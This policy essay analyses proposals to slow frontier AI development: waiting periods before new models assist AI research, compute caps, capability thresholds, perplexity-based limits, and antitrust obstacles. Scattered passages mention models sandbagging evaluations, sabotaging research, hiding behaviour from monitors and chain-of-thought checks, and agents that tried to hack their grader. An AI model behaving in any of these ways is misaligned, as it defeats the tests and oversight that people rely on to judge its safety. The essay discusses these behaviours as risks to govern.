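Amodei's wording leaves unclear whether a series of small upgrades can add up to trigger a wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agency counts a gain of 10 points on some index as significant, and a company improves its model by 4 points every month. If the agency compares each version with the one before it, no upgrade triggers a wait, yet the model gains 48 points in a year. Under annawang's rule, the agency would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so the third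 upgrade, which brings the total gain to 12 points, would have to wait.

Even this depends on accurate scores. A company could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could expose this by training the model further on such tasks and seeing whether its scores jump. Any estimate of the delay also depends on whether the wait applies to small upgrades. Lifland assumes that it applies to every incremental improvement, which he describes as a generous assumption.

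**Ordinary coding help.** A researcher asks the new model to fix a bug in a program that trains its successor. Read literally, the rule forbids this, since the fix helps to improve a future frontier model. But the researcher might also ask for help with the software that schedules all the company's computing jobs, which would make every experiment a little faster. The rule sets no minimum contribution below which help stops counting, and it has no exception for the "mundane and unremarkable" uses that Amodei places at the harmless end of his range. The AI Futures Project's phrase "conducted or assisted" would more clearly cover the bug fix, and the question hardly arises under annawang's rule, which forbids nearly all internal use. A strict reading would not hinder the researcher much, because the previous model can probably fix the bug.

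A company might have its new model write a million worked solutions to programming problems and train its next model on them during the waiting period. Amodei's wording covers this, because the new model would be directly improving a later one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also count generating and filtering data as capabilities work.

It is less clear whether the company could generate the solutions on day 20, store them and start training on day 91. A sensible law would forbid the generation as well as the training. Otherwise the company could spend the whole wait generating data to train on later. A model on sale also produces enormous numbers of answers for customers. The AI Futures Project's separate proposal to limit research computing would have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. A waiting period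 would need a similar ban.

**Safety research that also raises capability.** Suppose a safety team uses the new model to develop a method that stops agents from cheating on programming tasks, and the method also makes the next model a better programmer. Amodei's proposed law would forbid using the model to *enhance* later models, which seems to depend on the research's effects. Anthropic's voluntary rule depends on purpose, since it covers research "aimed at" enhancing later models, and according to Parekh it lets safety and security work continue. The team could therefore do this work under Anthropic's rule, but it is unclear whether the proposed law would allow it.

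A test of purpose would encourage companies to relabel capabilities research as safety research, while a test of effects would stop some of the safety work that the wait is meant to make time for. Dean and Larsen count any work that benefits both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. It also suggests allowing safety research only on computing power whose results the company has to publish. A company that did capabilities research there would be paying for results that its competitors could also use.

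A company might release its new model on day 10, and a competitor's engineers might then buy access and use it to build their own next model. Amodei's rule restricts what the model may do but doesn't specify who is using it, so it could apply to the competitor too. Or it could apply to the developer alone, because he presents the principles as duties of frontier companies. If Congress chose the narrower version, two American companies could each do their research with the other's new model without waiting.

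No wording of the law would bind rivals in China, so Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research while American companies wait. Those rivals could still distil the models' answers on other subjects.

The rule clearly permits a company to keep using its previous model during the waiting period. Gould and Bostock point out that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The company can also run more copies of the old model or give it better tools. The case is harder if the company trains the old model on the new one's answers and calls the result an update. That update might be nearly as capable as the model that has to wait, and the law would have to treat it as a new model.

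### Checking compliance

An auditor could establish quite easily when a model's wait began and ended, especially with a hash on file, but would find it much harder to establish what the company did with the model in between. According to Lifland, the auditor would have to verify that none of the company's internal computing jobs run the restricted model for research, that copies serving customers do no research that the company then brings back in, and that the company does no research of its own with a competitor's released model. The auditor would also have to account for all of the company's chips, because the company could otherwise break the rule on computers the auditor never sees.

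Dean and Larsen propose a log that could supply much of this evidence. For each use of a model, the company would record who ran it, when, on which chips, and whether the output later went into training. Internal uses would also be linked to any research jobs they started. An auditor could find every use of the restricted model during the waiting period and follow the links. The log would have gaps because some customers do not let the company keep their conversations, and a dishonest company could run its research through such an account. Embedded evaluators could question staff as well as read logs, and whistleblower protections would make it riskier for a company to hide a violation.

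Dean and Larsen designed their log mainly to measure how a company divides its computing power. They estimate that with extra safeguards the error could stay at around 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a compute cap, because a company would have to hide a lot of computing to gain much by breaking it. A waiting period is more vulnerable to small violations. A researcher could get a better training method from the new model using almost no computing power, then type it into the company's code by hand. Auditors have a better chance of catching thousands of agents that write code and run experiments around the clock. That is also the use most likely to speed up RSI, so imperfect checks could still stop much of what the rule is meant to prevent.

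## How much delay a waiting period would buy

Even if every company obeyed the rule, a 60-day wait would delay progress by less than 60 days, because each company would keep working with its previous model and lose only the extra speed the new one would have given it. These losses would add up with each new model, though, and over several models the total could exceed the length of a single wait.

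### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose each new model makes a company's research r times as fast as the previous one did, and the company must wait w days before using it. With the old model, the company spends those w days on work that would have taken only w/r days with the new one. The wait has therefore cost it

w − w/r = w(1 − 1/r) days.

With r = 1.5, the losses are as follows.

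| Length of the wait | Days lost per model | Days lost over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 5 | 28 |
| 60 days | 20 | 120 |
| 90 days | 30 | 180 |

If a new model is no better at research than the old one, r is 1 and even a very long wait does not delay the company's research. If the new model is enormously better, the wait delays that research by almost its full length.

A value of 1.5 would require quite a large jump between models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

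labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a new model doubles the effective labour and the computing power stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the model adds only 20 percent to the labour, progress becomes about 1.1 times as fast, and a 60-day wait delays progress by less than 6 days.

The number of models has a fairly small effect on the total delay. Six steps that each multiply research speed by 1.5 make research about 11 times as fast by the end. If a company got the same total speed-up from three larger steps, 60-day waits would delay it by 100 days, compared with about 132 days for twelve smaller steps. The total delay stays below w × ln R for any number of steps, where w is the length of each wait, R is the total speed-up and ln is the natural logarithm. Here that limit is about 146 days.

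So each further doubling of research speed adds at most about 42 days to the delay from a 60-day wait. For the delay to reach a year, AI would have to make research more than 400 times as fast with 60-day waits, or nearly 60 times as fast with 90-day waits.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project estimates these effects with a computer simulation, the AI Futures Model. The simulation measures AI progress by *effective compute*, which, like Cotra's measure of capability, is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Research effort, which combines human labour, AI labour and the chips available for experiments, raises that efficiency. A waiting period reduces research effort because the research has to rely on older AI.

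The simulation also requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to automate each kind of work. The first level is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they first estimated this level from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of coding tasks AI can complete. They admit that this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be long enough.

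In August they came to prefer a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. If AI now makes programmers twice as fast, it will make them three times as fast after one more doubling and five times as fast after two.

Lifland reports the delays to two later milestones:

- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** (SAR) fully automates AI research. Roughly, a company would rather have only these AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
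- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

His median estimates for the two waiting periods are as follows.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
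| 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people. The delay is about one waiting period by the first milestone and roughly two by the second. By the illustration's arithmetic, AI would have to make research at least 2.7 times as fast to produce the first delay and at least 7.4 times as fast to produce the second.

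Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because a software overhang builds up during the delay. The 14-day wait causes less of this build-up and recurs with each new model.

### What the estimates assume

Lifland assumes that the 60 to 90 day wait starts in January 2027, when the new Congress first meets. This is generous, because no bill could realistically pass and take effect that quickly. He also assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement. In the illustration, if only three of the six models were different enough to trigger a wait, a 60-day wait would cause 60 days of delay instead of 120.

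The starting date matters because the AI Futures Project expects the first milestone soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent, depending on the forecaster. If they are right, a law that took effect in January 2028 would probably be too late to delay the full automation of AI research.

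Most of the estimated delay also comes from acceleration that has not happened yet. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that Anthropic currently makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. If Anthropic gave up AI help altogether for 60 days, it would lose about 25 days of progress at its current pace. The proposed rule would take away only the newest model, so one 60-day wait today would delay Anthropic by considerably less than 25 days.

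The figure of 1.7 surprised the forecasters. In August, even their most aggressive simulations gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. After METR's report, they kept only the simulated histories that matched it, and half of those had a SAR by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, that date moved later, because the earlier histories had usually assumed faster growth. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

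Lifland and colleagues published these results in a hurry and called their explanations of the error highly preliminary. The simulation was wrong about the next three months, so it could also be wrong about 2027. Its estimates of delay are probably more reliable than its dates, because each compares two simulated futures that share many errors. But if the simulation overestimates how much AI will speed up research, it will also overestimate the delay.

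### Other estimates

Gould and Bostock used the same simulation to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are a little longer than Lifland's for white-collar automation, perhaps because superintelligence comes later and more waits have accumulated by then. An error in the AI Futures Model would affect both sets of estimates, so these results do not independently confirm his. The illustration's 120 days is close to their 126 only by chance.

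Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not provide the "extra year or two" he hopes for. That is a fair criticism of a 60-day wait, but Amodei proposes 60 days only as the initial length and would let an agency extend it. He also proposes other ways to slow companies down.

According to Lifland's figures, each day of a 90-day wait delays white-collar automation by about 1.7 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying automation by a year would require a wait of roughly seven months. The ratio would probably fall as the wait got longer, so the wait needed may be closer to the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested in August.

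Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the same goal, a delay of about a year, could be reached by letting companies use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to improve capabilities from January 2027. Their estimate is only approximately comparable with Lifland's figures because they measure the delay to the intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI research) rather than to white-collar automation. They also favour this kind of limit, and they too assume an unrealistically early start.

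Häggström made a much simpler calculation for Anthropic's voluntary wait. He assumed that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude needs six more generations to reach the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days give

6 × 14 = 84 days.

Häggström also assumed that research stops completely during each wait and that the company does not stockpile methods to use afterwards. In the illustration, this is the case where r is infinite. Anthropic will keep using its previous model during the waits, so 84 days overestimates the delay over six generations. Häggström chose these assumptions to favour Amodei, and he thinks even six generations may be far too many. With three, the total delay would be 42 days.

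He did not apply this method to the 60 to 90 day wait. Over six generations, it would give a total delay of 360 to 540 days, about the extra year that Amodei wants. But the waits would add up to that much delay only if a company stopped its capabilities research during each one, which the proposed rule does not require.

### Delaying automation and delaying superintelligence

A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than it delays the full automation of AI research, which is a step towards it. The waits continue after automation, so the delay keeps growing. How much it grows depends on how fast progress becomes once AI does the research.

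Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. After that, progress could speed up further or slow down.

If progress accelerates, companies might finish a new model every three weeks. With a 60-day wait, they would then have to do research with a model about three generations old, and that research could go much slower than it would with the newest model. If progress slows, successive models will differ less and each wait will slow research only slightly. Superintelligence might then be years away with or without the rule, so a delay of a few months would matter less.

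The length of the delay also depends on whether automation is counted from when a suitable model exists or from when the company can use it. Suppose the rule makes a company finish training a SAR two months late, and the company must then wait another 60 to 90 days before the SAR may work on the next model. Research would then become fully automated four to five months late. If Lifland's simulation dates the milestone from the end of training, this would help to explain why the delay to his second milestone is so much longer.

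Extra months late in the takeoff may also be more useful than extra months now. The AI Futures Project argues that going too fast is more dangerous at that stage, and that more capable AI could help with alignment research and governing the technology. Compared with the group's proposed limits on computing power, a waiting period allows faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. Two rules that delay superintelligence equally could therefore differ in how much they improve safety. The argument assumes that people can trust the more capable AI enough to use its help.

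### Reasons the figures may be too high

Tadepalli challenges METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, their company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. Once he allows for this, AI's share falls below 50 percent. If Anthropic's progress has doubled and AI caused less than half of the increase, AI makes it less than 1.5 times as fast. Giving up all AI help for 60 days would then delay progress by less than 20 days, compared with the 25 implied by Lifland and colleagues' figure. Tadepalli's result is an argument for limiting research computing over restricting the use of AI.

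*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes much further in treating computing power as the source of progress. In its theoretical model, better methods come from experiments, whose only input is computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, AI's time horizons also grow half as fast. The calculation does not include AI labour, so it implies that a rule restricting the use of AI models in research would cause no delay. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out runaway progress from software alone. METR's findings at Anthropic count against an assumption this strict, since they suggest that help from AI has already made a difference.

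ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapts the AI Futures Project's approach to allow for research skills that AI may learn slowly. A researcher can quickly check whether a method that worked in a small experiment also works in a large one. It is much harder to tell whether a higher score means that the model has become more useful in the real world. In his main scenario, AI improves at the first kind of judgement six times as fast as at the second.

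This version of the simulation predicts a TED-AI in February 2029. When ronbodkin lets both skills improve at the faster rate, the date moves to June 2027. Changing this one assumption shifts the forecast by 20 months, at least four times the delay Lifland expects from Amodei's rule. If the slower rate is correct, new models will also speed up research less than Lifland expects, so each wait will probably cause less delay.

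Companies could also adapt to the rule, for instance by spending the wait collecting promising ideas for the new model to test on the first day it is available. The 14-day figures also apply only to a company that keeps waiting throughout the takeoff. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment, and not all of its competitors have promised to wait. If Anthropic lost four weeks and a rival that did not wait was two weeks behind, the world would reach the milestone only two weeks later than it would have without the wait.

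### Reasons they may be too low

Lifland's figures for the proposed rule assume a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the agency could keep a model out of use for longer if testers caught it sabotaging research. One such decision could cause more delay than several ordinary waits. A simulation that applies the same fixed wait to every model omits this extra delay.

The rule might limit the quality of the company's training data as well as its research labour, since the old model may not be able to write data as good as the new one's. More copies of the old model would then be a poor substitute for the new one, and the company would lose more from each wait than a simulation based on research effort predicts. The delay would also be longer if Congress decided that further training restarts the waiting period.

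A longer delay would also use up more of the American lead over China. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that lead at 4 to 8 months, but it thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because China relies heavily on American models and methods. Lifland estimates that Amodei's rule would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which is less than half of that year. If a 90-day wait instead caused a ten-month delay, it would use up most of the year.

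## Limits on the pace of the whole industry

A waiting period slows AI research only by withholding the newest model's help. Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, is broader. It calls for a law that moderates how fast capabilities advance at all frontier companies, whether the advance comes from better AI, more chips or cleverer people. The power to block a single dangerous model would not do this, because five companies could each build models that pass every test and still advance capabilities faster than safety research can keep up.

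Johnson reports that Amodei describes two ways to limit the industry's pace. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, or it could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements ...", as Lifland quotes him. Amodei is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

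### Rewarding safety work

Two companies might have equally capable models, but only one has spent a year building monitors that catch misbehaving agents. Under the threshold method, that company can go ahead while the other catches up on safety, so it recovers the cost of the work through sales. Under a compute cap, both get the same allowance, and the first company gains no advantage from its monitors. Thresholds would therefore reinforce by law what Amodei hopes the Race to the Top achieves through competition.

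But the incentive works only if the test is good. If the assessor can't tell a safe model from one that merely looks safe, a company can earn the reward just as well by improving how safe its model looks. Cotra's complaint that the science of this risk is "nascent" matters more here than for a decision about one model, because the speed of the whole industry would depend on assessors' judgements.

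Anthropic also has an interest in the choice. It has built its reputation on safety and may expect to satisfy an assessor sooner than its rivals, whereas a cap would restrict it as much as them. Legislators should know about this interest, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

### The case for compute caps

The AI Futures Project prefers caps to the threshold method, which relies on **safety cases**, documented, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lifland refers readers to his group's post *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

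One reason to favour a cap is that counting chips is easier than judging a model's intentions. A cap therefore requires fewer of the contested judgements that Lifland accepts when a government blocks a single model.

Dean and Larsen add that a rule slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as computing power or labour, or makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. A safety requirement that companies can easily meet does neither. If Lifland is right that alignment will take many years, no company could honestly meet a strict requirement soon, and the assessors would have to choose between stopping the industry for years and accepting weak arguments. A cap slows development from its first day, even if nobody agrees on how dangerous the models are.

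With thresholds, the government would still have to audit chips, because companies could easily ignore safeguards on hidden computers, just as they could ignore waiting periods. Dean and Larsen therefore think nearly every approach to pacing, including those built on safety requirements, would benefit from verified accounts of how companies use their computing power.

In one example, a company spends about 66 percent of its computing on improving capabilities, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on other research, including safety. The rest runs misuse filters or sits idle. After a reallocation, capabilities get 20 percent, customers 51 percent and other research 11 percent, so the company still uses its chips and sells far more of their output.

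The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not advance capabilities. A project's chance of being chosen would rise with its share of the computing. Even a sample this small could catch hidden capabilities work. If 10 percent of the supposedly harmless computing goes to such work, the chance that all 30 draws miss it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If the hidden share is only 1 percent, a single sample misses it 74 percent of the time, but a year of samples would almost certainly catch it. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that readers can recognise capabilities work from a description the company wrote.

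Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that misclassify capabilities work or run it on outside computers, partly because both can happen without anyone lying. They admit they have no precise definition of capabilities work. They estimate an auditing error of about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all a company's computing, a company with a 15 percent cap could use 21 percent, two-fifths more than its allowance.

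Anthropic published some of the data in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and measured how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. But these are Anthropic's own figures, and it dropped METR's planned check of them, so outside auditing has yet to have its first real test.

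Dean and Larsen say that even if a cap gained the year they hope for, that year would most likely not prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

### Where the freed computing power should go

In Dean and Larsen's example, most of the computing power taken from capabilities research goes to customers. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether safety researchers should instead take computing power from customers. In his model, a company divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk of later catastrophe. A regulator tries to minimise that risk, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how late any capability may arrive.

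Taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking them from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but exposes the world to each level of capability for longer. Gan finds that moving customers' chips to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on the risk assumed for development at full speed. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

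If that held in reality, a government could get most of the available safety without slowing the frontier, and neither of Amodei's methods would add much. But the model assumes that more computing power reliably buys safety knowledge, which is exactly what people dispute about alignment. It also limits how long the regulator may delay any capability, so it cannot show what a delay of many years would achieve. (The better of the two outcomes is also still a one in seven chance of catastrophe.)

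### One fast-moving company under each method

Suppose a company has one million chips and uses 660,000 of them to improve capabilities, the same share as in Dean and Larsen's example. A 15 percent cap would limit it to 150,000, about 23 percent as many. Greenblatt's formula gives research compute an exponent of 0.45, so the company's software would improve roughly half as fast (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.51). The true slowdown would be larger, because new training runs and the AI agents that help with capabilities research would have to share those 150,000 chips.

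The company might own two million chips a year later. The same 15 percent would then allow it 300,000, so a cap written as a percentage loosens as the company grows. To keep the allowance at 150,000, the government would have to lower the cap to 7.5 percent. It could instead allow every company the same number of chips, but the largest companies would lose the most and fight that limit hardest.

Suppose the same company is under the threshold method, again with invented numbers. The agency has decided that once a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, its developer must show that its monitors catch 99 out of 100 attempts at sabotage. The company's new model crosses the threshold in April, but the monitors catch only 90. The agency blocks the model until June, when the company's improved monitors meet the requirement. The company has lost two months, but less than that in research,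 because experiments on its other 660,000 chips continued through the spring and the next model will use their results.

If the monitors had caught 99 attempts in April, the company would have lost no time. Amodei would presumably count this as a success, because safety had kept up with capability and the company had a strong reason to make sure it did. Someone else might doubt that catching 99 out of 100 attempts in a test is good evidence about a model that can hide its behavior. To that person, the company would be racing ahead with little proof that its model was safe. The choice between the methods depends largely on how much one trusts the test result.

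A law could combine them by giving every company a low cap at first and a higher one as it meets safety milestones. That would keep much of Amodei's incentive, and a mistake by the assessors would let a company go somewhat faster instead of removing the limit altogether.

### The federal centre that might decide

According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that new legislation could empower the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted. The waiting-period proposal also refers forward to "a qualified agency", so he may have the same body in mind for extending the wait.

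The Center's name appears to be that of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, updated to follow Trump's order that federal agencies write "super intelligence". That office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Under its 2025 mandate, it helped to write standards and tested models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons through voluntary agreements with their developers. It could advise a company to hold a model back but could not force it to. Amodei's appeal for new legislation implies that the Center still cannot order a pause.

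Congress would therefore have to give it a regulator's powers to demand data, issue binding orders and impose penalties. It would also need different staff for each method. Auditors who can trace computing jobs could enforce a cap, but thresholds would require researchers who can challenge a frontier company's best people about alignment.

The Center is supposed to slow innovation down, which fits poorly with its mission of "advancing innovation." The United States once made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Critics thought the agency favored promotion, and in 1974 Congress split it and gave safety to a new regulator. The Center would also be part of a department whose secretary answers to the president. If the Center could choose whether to order pauses, it might order none under Trump, who says AI companies should police themselves.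 Congress could reduce that risk by specifying in the law when the Center must act.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman set out their own plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

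This is broadly Amodei's second method, except that he wants a government to apply the thresholds, while OpenAI proposes that the companies agree on them. OpenAI also suggests a way to measure capability, which Amodei's principle requires but does not include. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had proposed the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts text. After pretraining, the model reads a text it has never seen and assigns a probability to each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

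loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models for the first time, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that successive drops in loss brought fluent conversation, then expert-level skill in cybersecurity, then the ability to solve open mathematical problems.

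*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. To get there from 0.76, OpenAI needs only a quarter to a third of the improvement it has made since GPT-3.5. Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be, and admits that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse. Many of them rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

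He wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to those chain-of-thought monitors. But he does not say where the limit should be. Constantin points out that the November 30 post doesn't either, and that it names nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. In a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

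Downes is right about the plan as it stands, since a company can hardly break a limit that has no number. Pachocki's milestone is more promising because, if outsiders could verify that a new kind of monitor works, companies could not declare themselves ready to move on just on their own word.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three faults in it as the basis for a limit.

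Loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. In **reinforcement learning**, a later stage, the developer rewards a model for successful answers and actions, and much of its skill at science and programming comes from there. Kaplan compares losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. These are his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
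| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. According to Kaplan, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The measure is also easy to game, because the loss depends on the training data and the format of the test. A company subject to a limit would want its model to score badly. It could, for instance, leave most code out of pretraining so that the model predicted the test code poorly. It could then teach the model to program afterwards.

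Kaplan's third objection is that if governments or companies capped pretraining alone, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". His concern is reasonable because training that rewards results can also reward cheating, as with the agents that tried to hack their grader in July. A limit on loss could therefore produce models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

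Companies are also hard to compare. Each measures loss on its own private code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models each give a word a probability of one in four, a model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 on it. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average loss per token is 0.69, although its prediction is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and an independent tester could run every model on the same secret text, but neither step would solve the reinforcement learning problem.

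The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests, since Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to combine several indicators, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two track the dangers more directly than loss does, but they are much harder to measure, as METR found when it tried to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic.

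Perplexity has an advantage over counting the chips in a training run, because a better method lowers a model's loss even if the number of chips stays the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who observes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Dean and Larsen's cap instead addresses such gains by limiting the research in which companies discover better methods.

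### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Even if the leading companies all want a slower pace, American antitrust law makes it risky for them to arrange one without Congress. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could well be one, since customers lose the better products that competition would have brought them. Customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses, and in serious cases executives can go to prison.

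A good motive is a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court replied that exempting dangerous goods and services would practically repeal the Sherman Act. Companies can also face antitrust action without fixing prices. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled the same year. Even a public-spirited agreement can prompt an investigation. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to make cleaner cars than federal rules required, though it dropped the matter within months.

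On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the first lawsuit over the AI slowdown. They allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, made an illegal agreement with competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

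The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and the rivals' public praise for Amodei's essay may not prove one. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint that alleges only parallel behaviour fails, because competitors often do the same thing for their own reasons. The courts also protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and much of what Amodei wrote was a request to governments. The suit looks weak based on what the companies had said by then.

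A plaintiff's case would look stronger if the companies did what OpenAI now proposes, because a shared promise not to cross a capability limit would supply the agreement that is missing here. Kaplan, summarising Pachocki's plan, writes that labs could use the measure "individually" and "each adopt" common limits. Separate decisions are legally safer, though a court can infer an agreement from decisions that match too closely.

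This is another reason for Amodei to want a statute, because companies that obey a legal limit have not conspired to set it. The narrow antitrust waiver he requested in September would be a smaller step and has a precedent. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. It did this during the Covid-19 pandemic to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate.

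A company that slows down alone makes no agreement, so Sacks has a strong legal basis for saying that OpenAI and Anthropic are free to do so. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a version that he thinks a company could survive. The company would stop capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. Irving doubts the common assumption that companies would more readily promise a conditional pause, in which each pauses only if the others do, because each would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, and companies seldom do that.

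Even his plan comes close to what the law forbids. The Federal Trade Commission treats an invitation to collude as illegal even if no one accepts it. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, over what the company had told investors about how it would set prices if its rival cooperated. A company that announced it would stay paused only as long as its competitors did would want a lawyer to review the wording first.

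## What Anthropic has delayed and what it has promised

After setting out his principles for a law, Amodei lists what Anthropic has already done to slow down on its own. He calls these "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time". Four of them are delays, and each holds back something different.

| What Anthropic holds back | Stated reason | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
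| Pretraining of its next model | The model's weights need better security, and its alignment needs work | Smaller-scale research | January, or later if progress disappoints |
| General release of new frontier models | The filters against misuse are too weak for more capable models | Sales of existing models | When the filters are good enough; no date |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Testing was unfinished, and monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Limited internal use | No date; Amodei describes it in the past tense |
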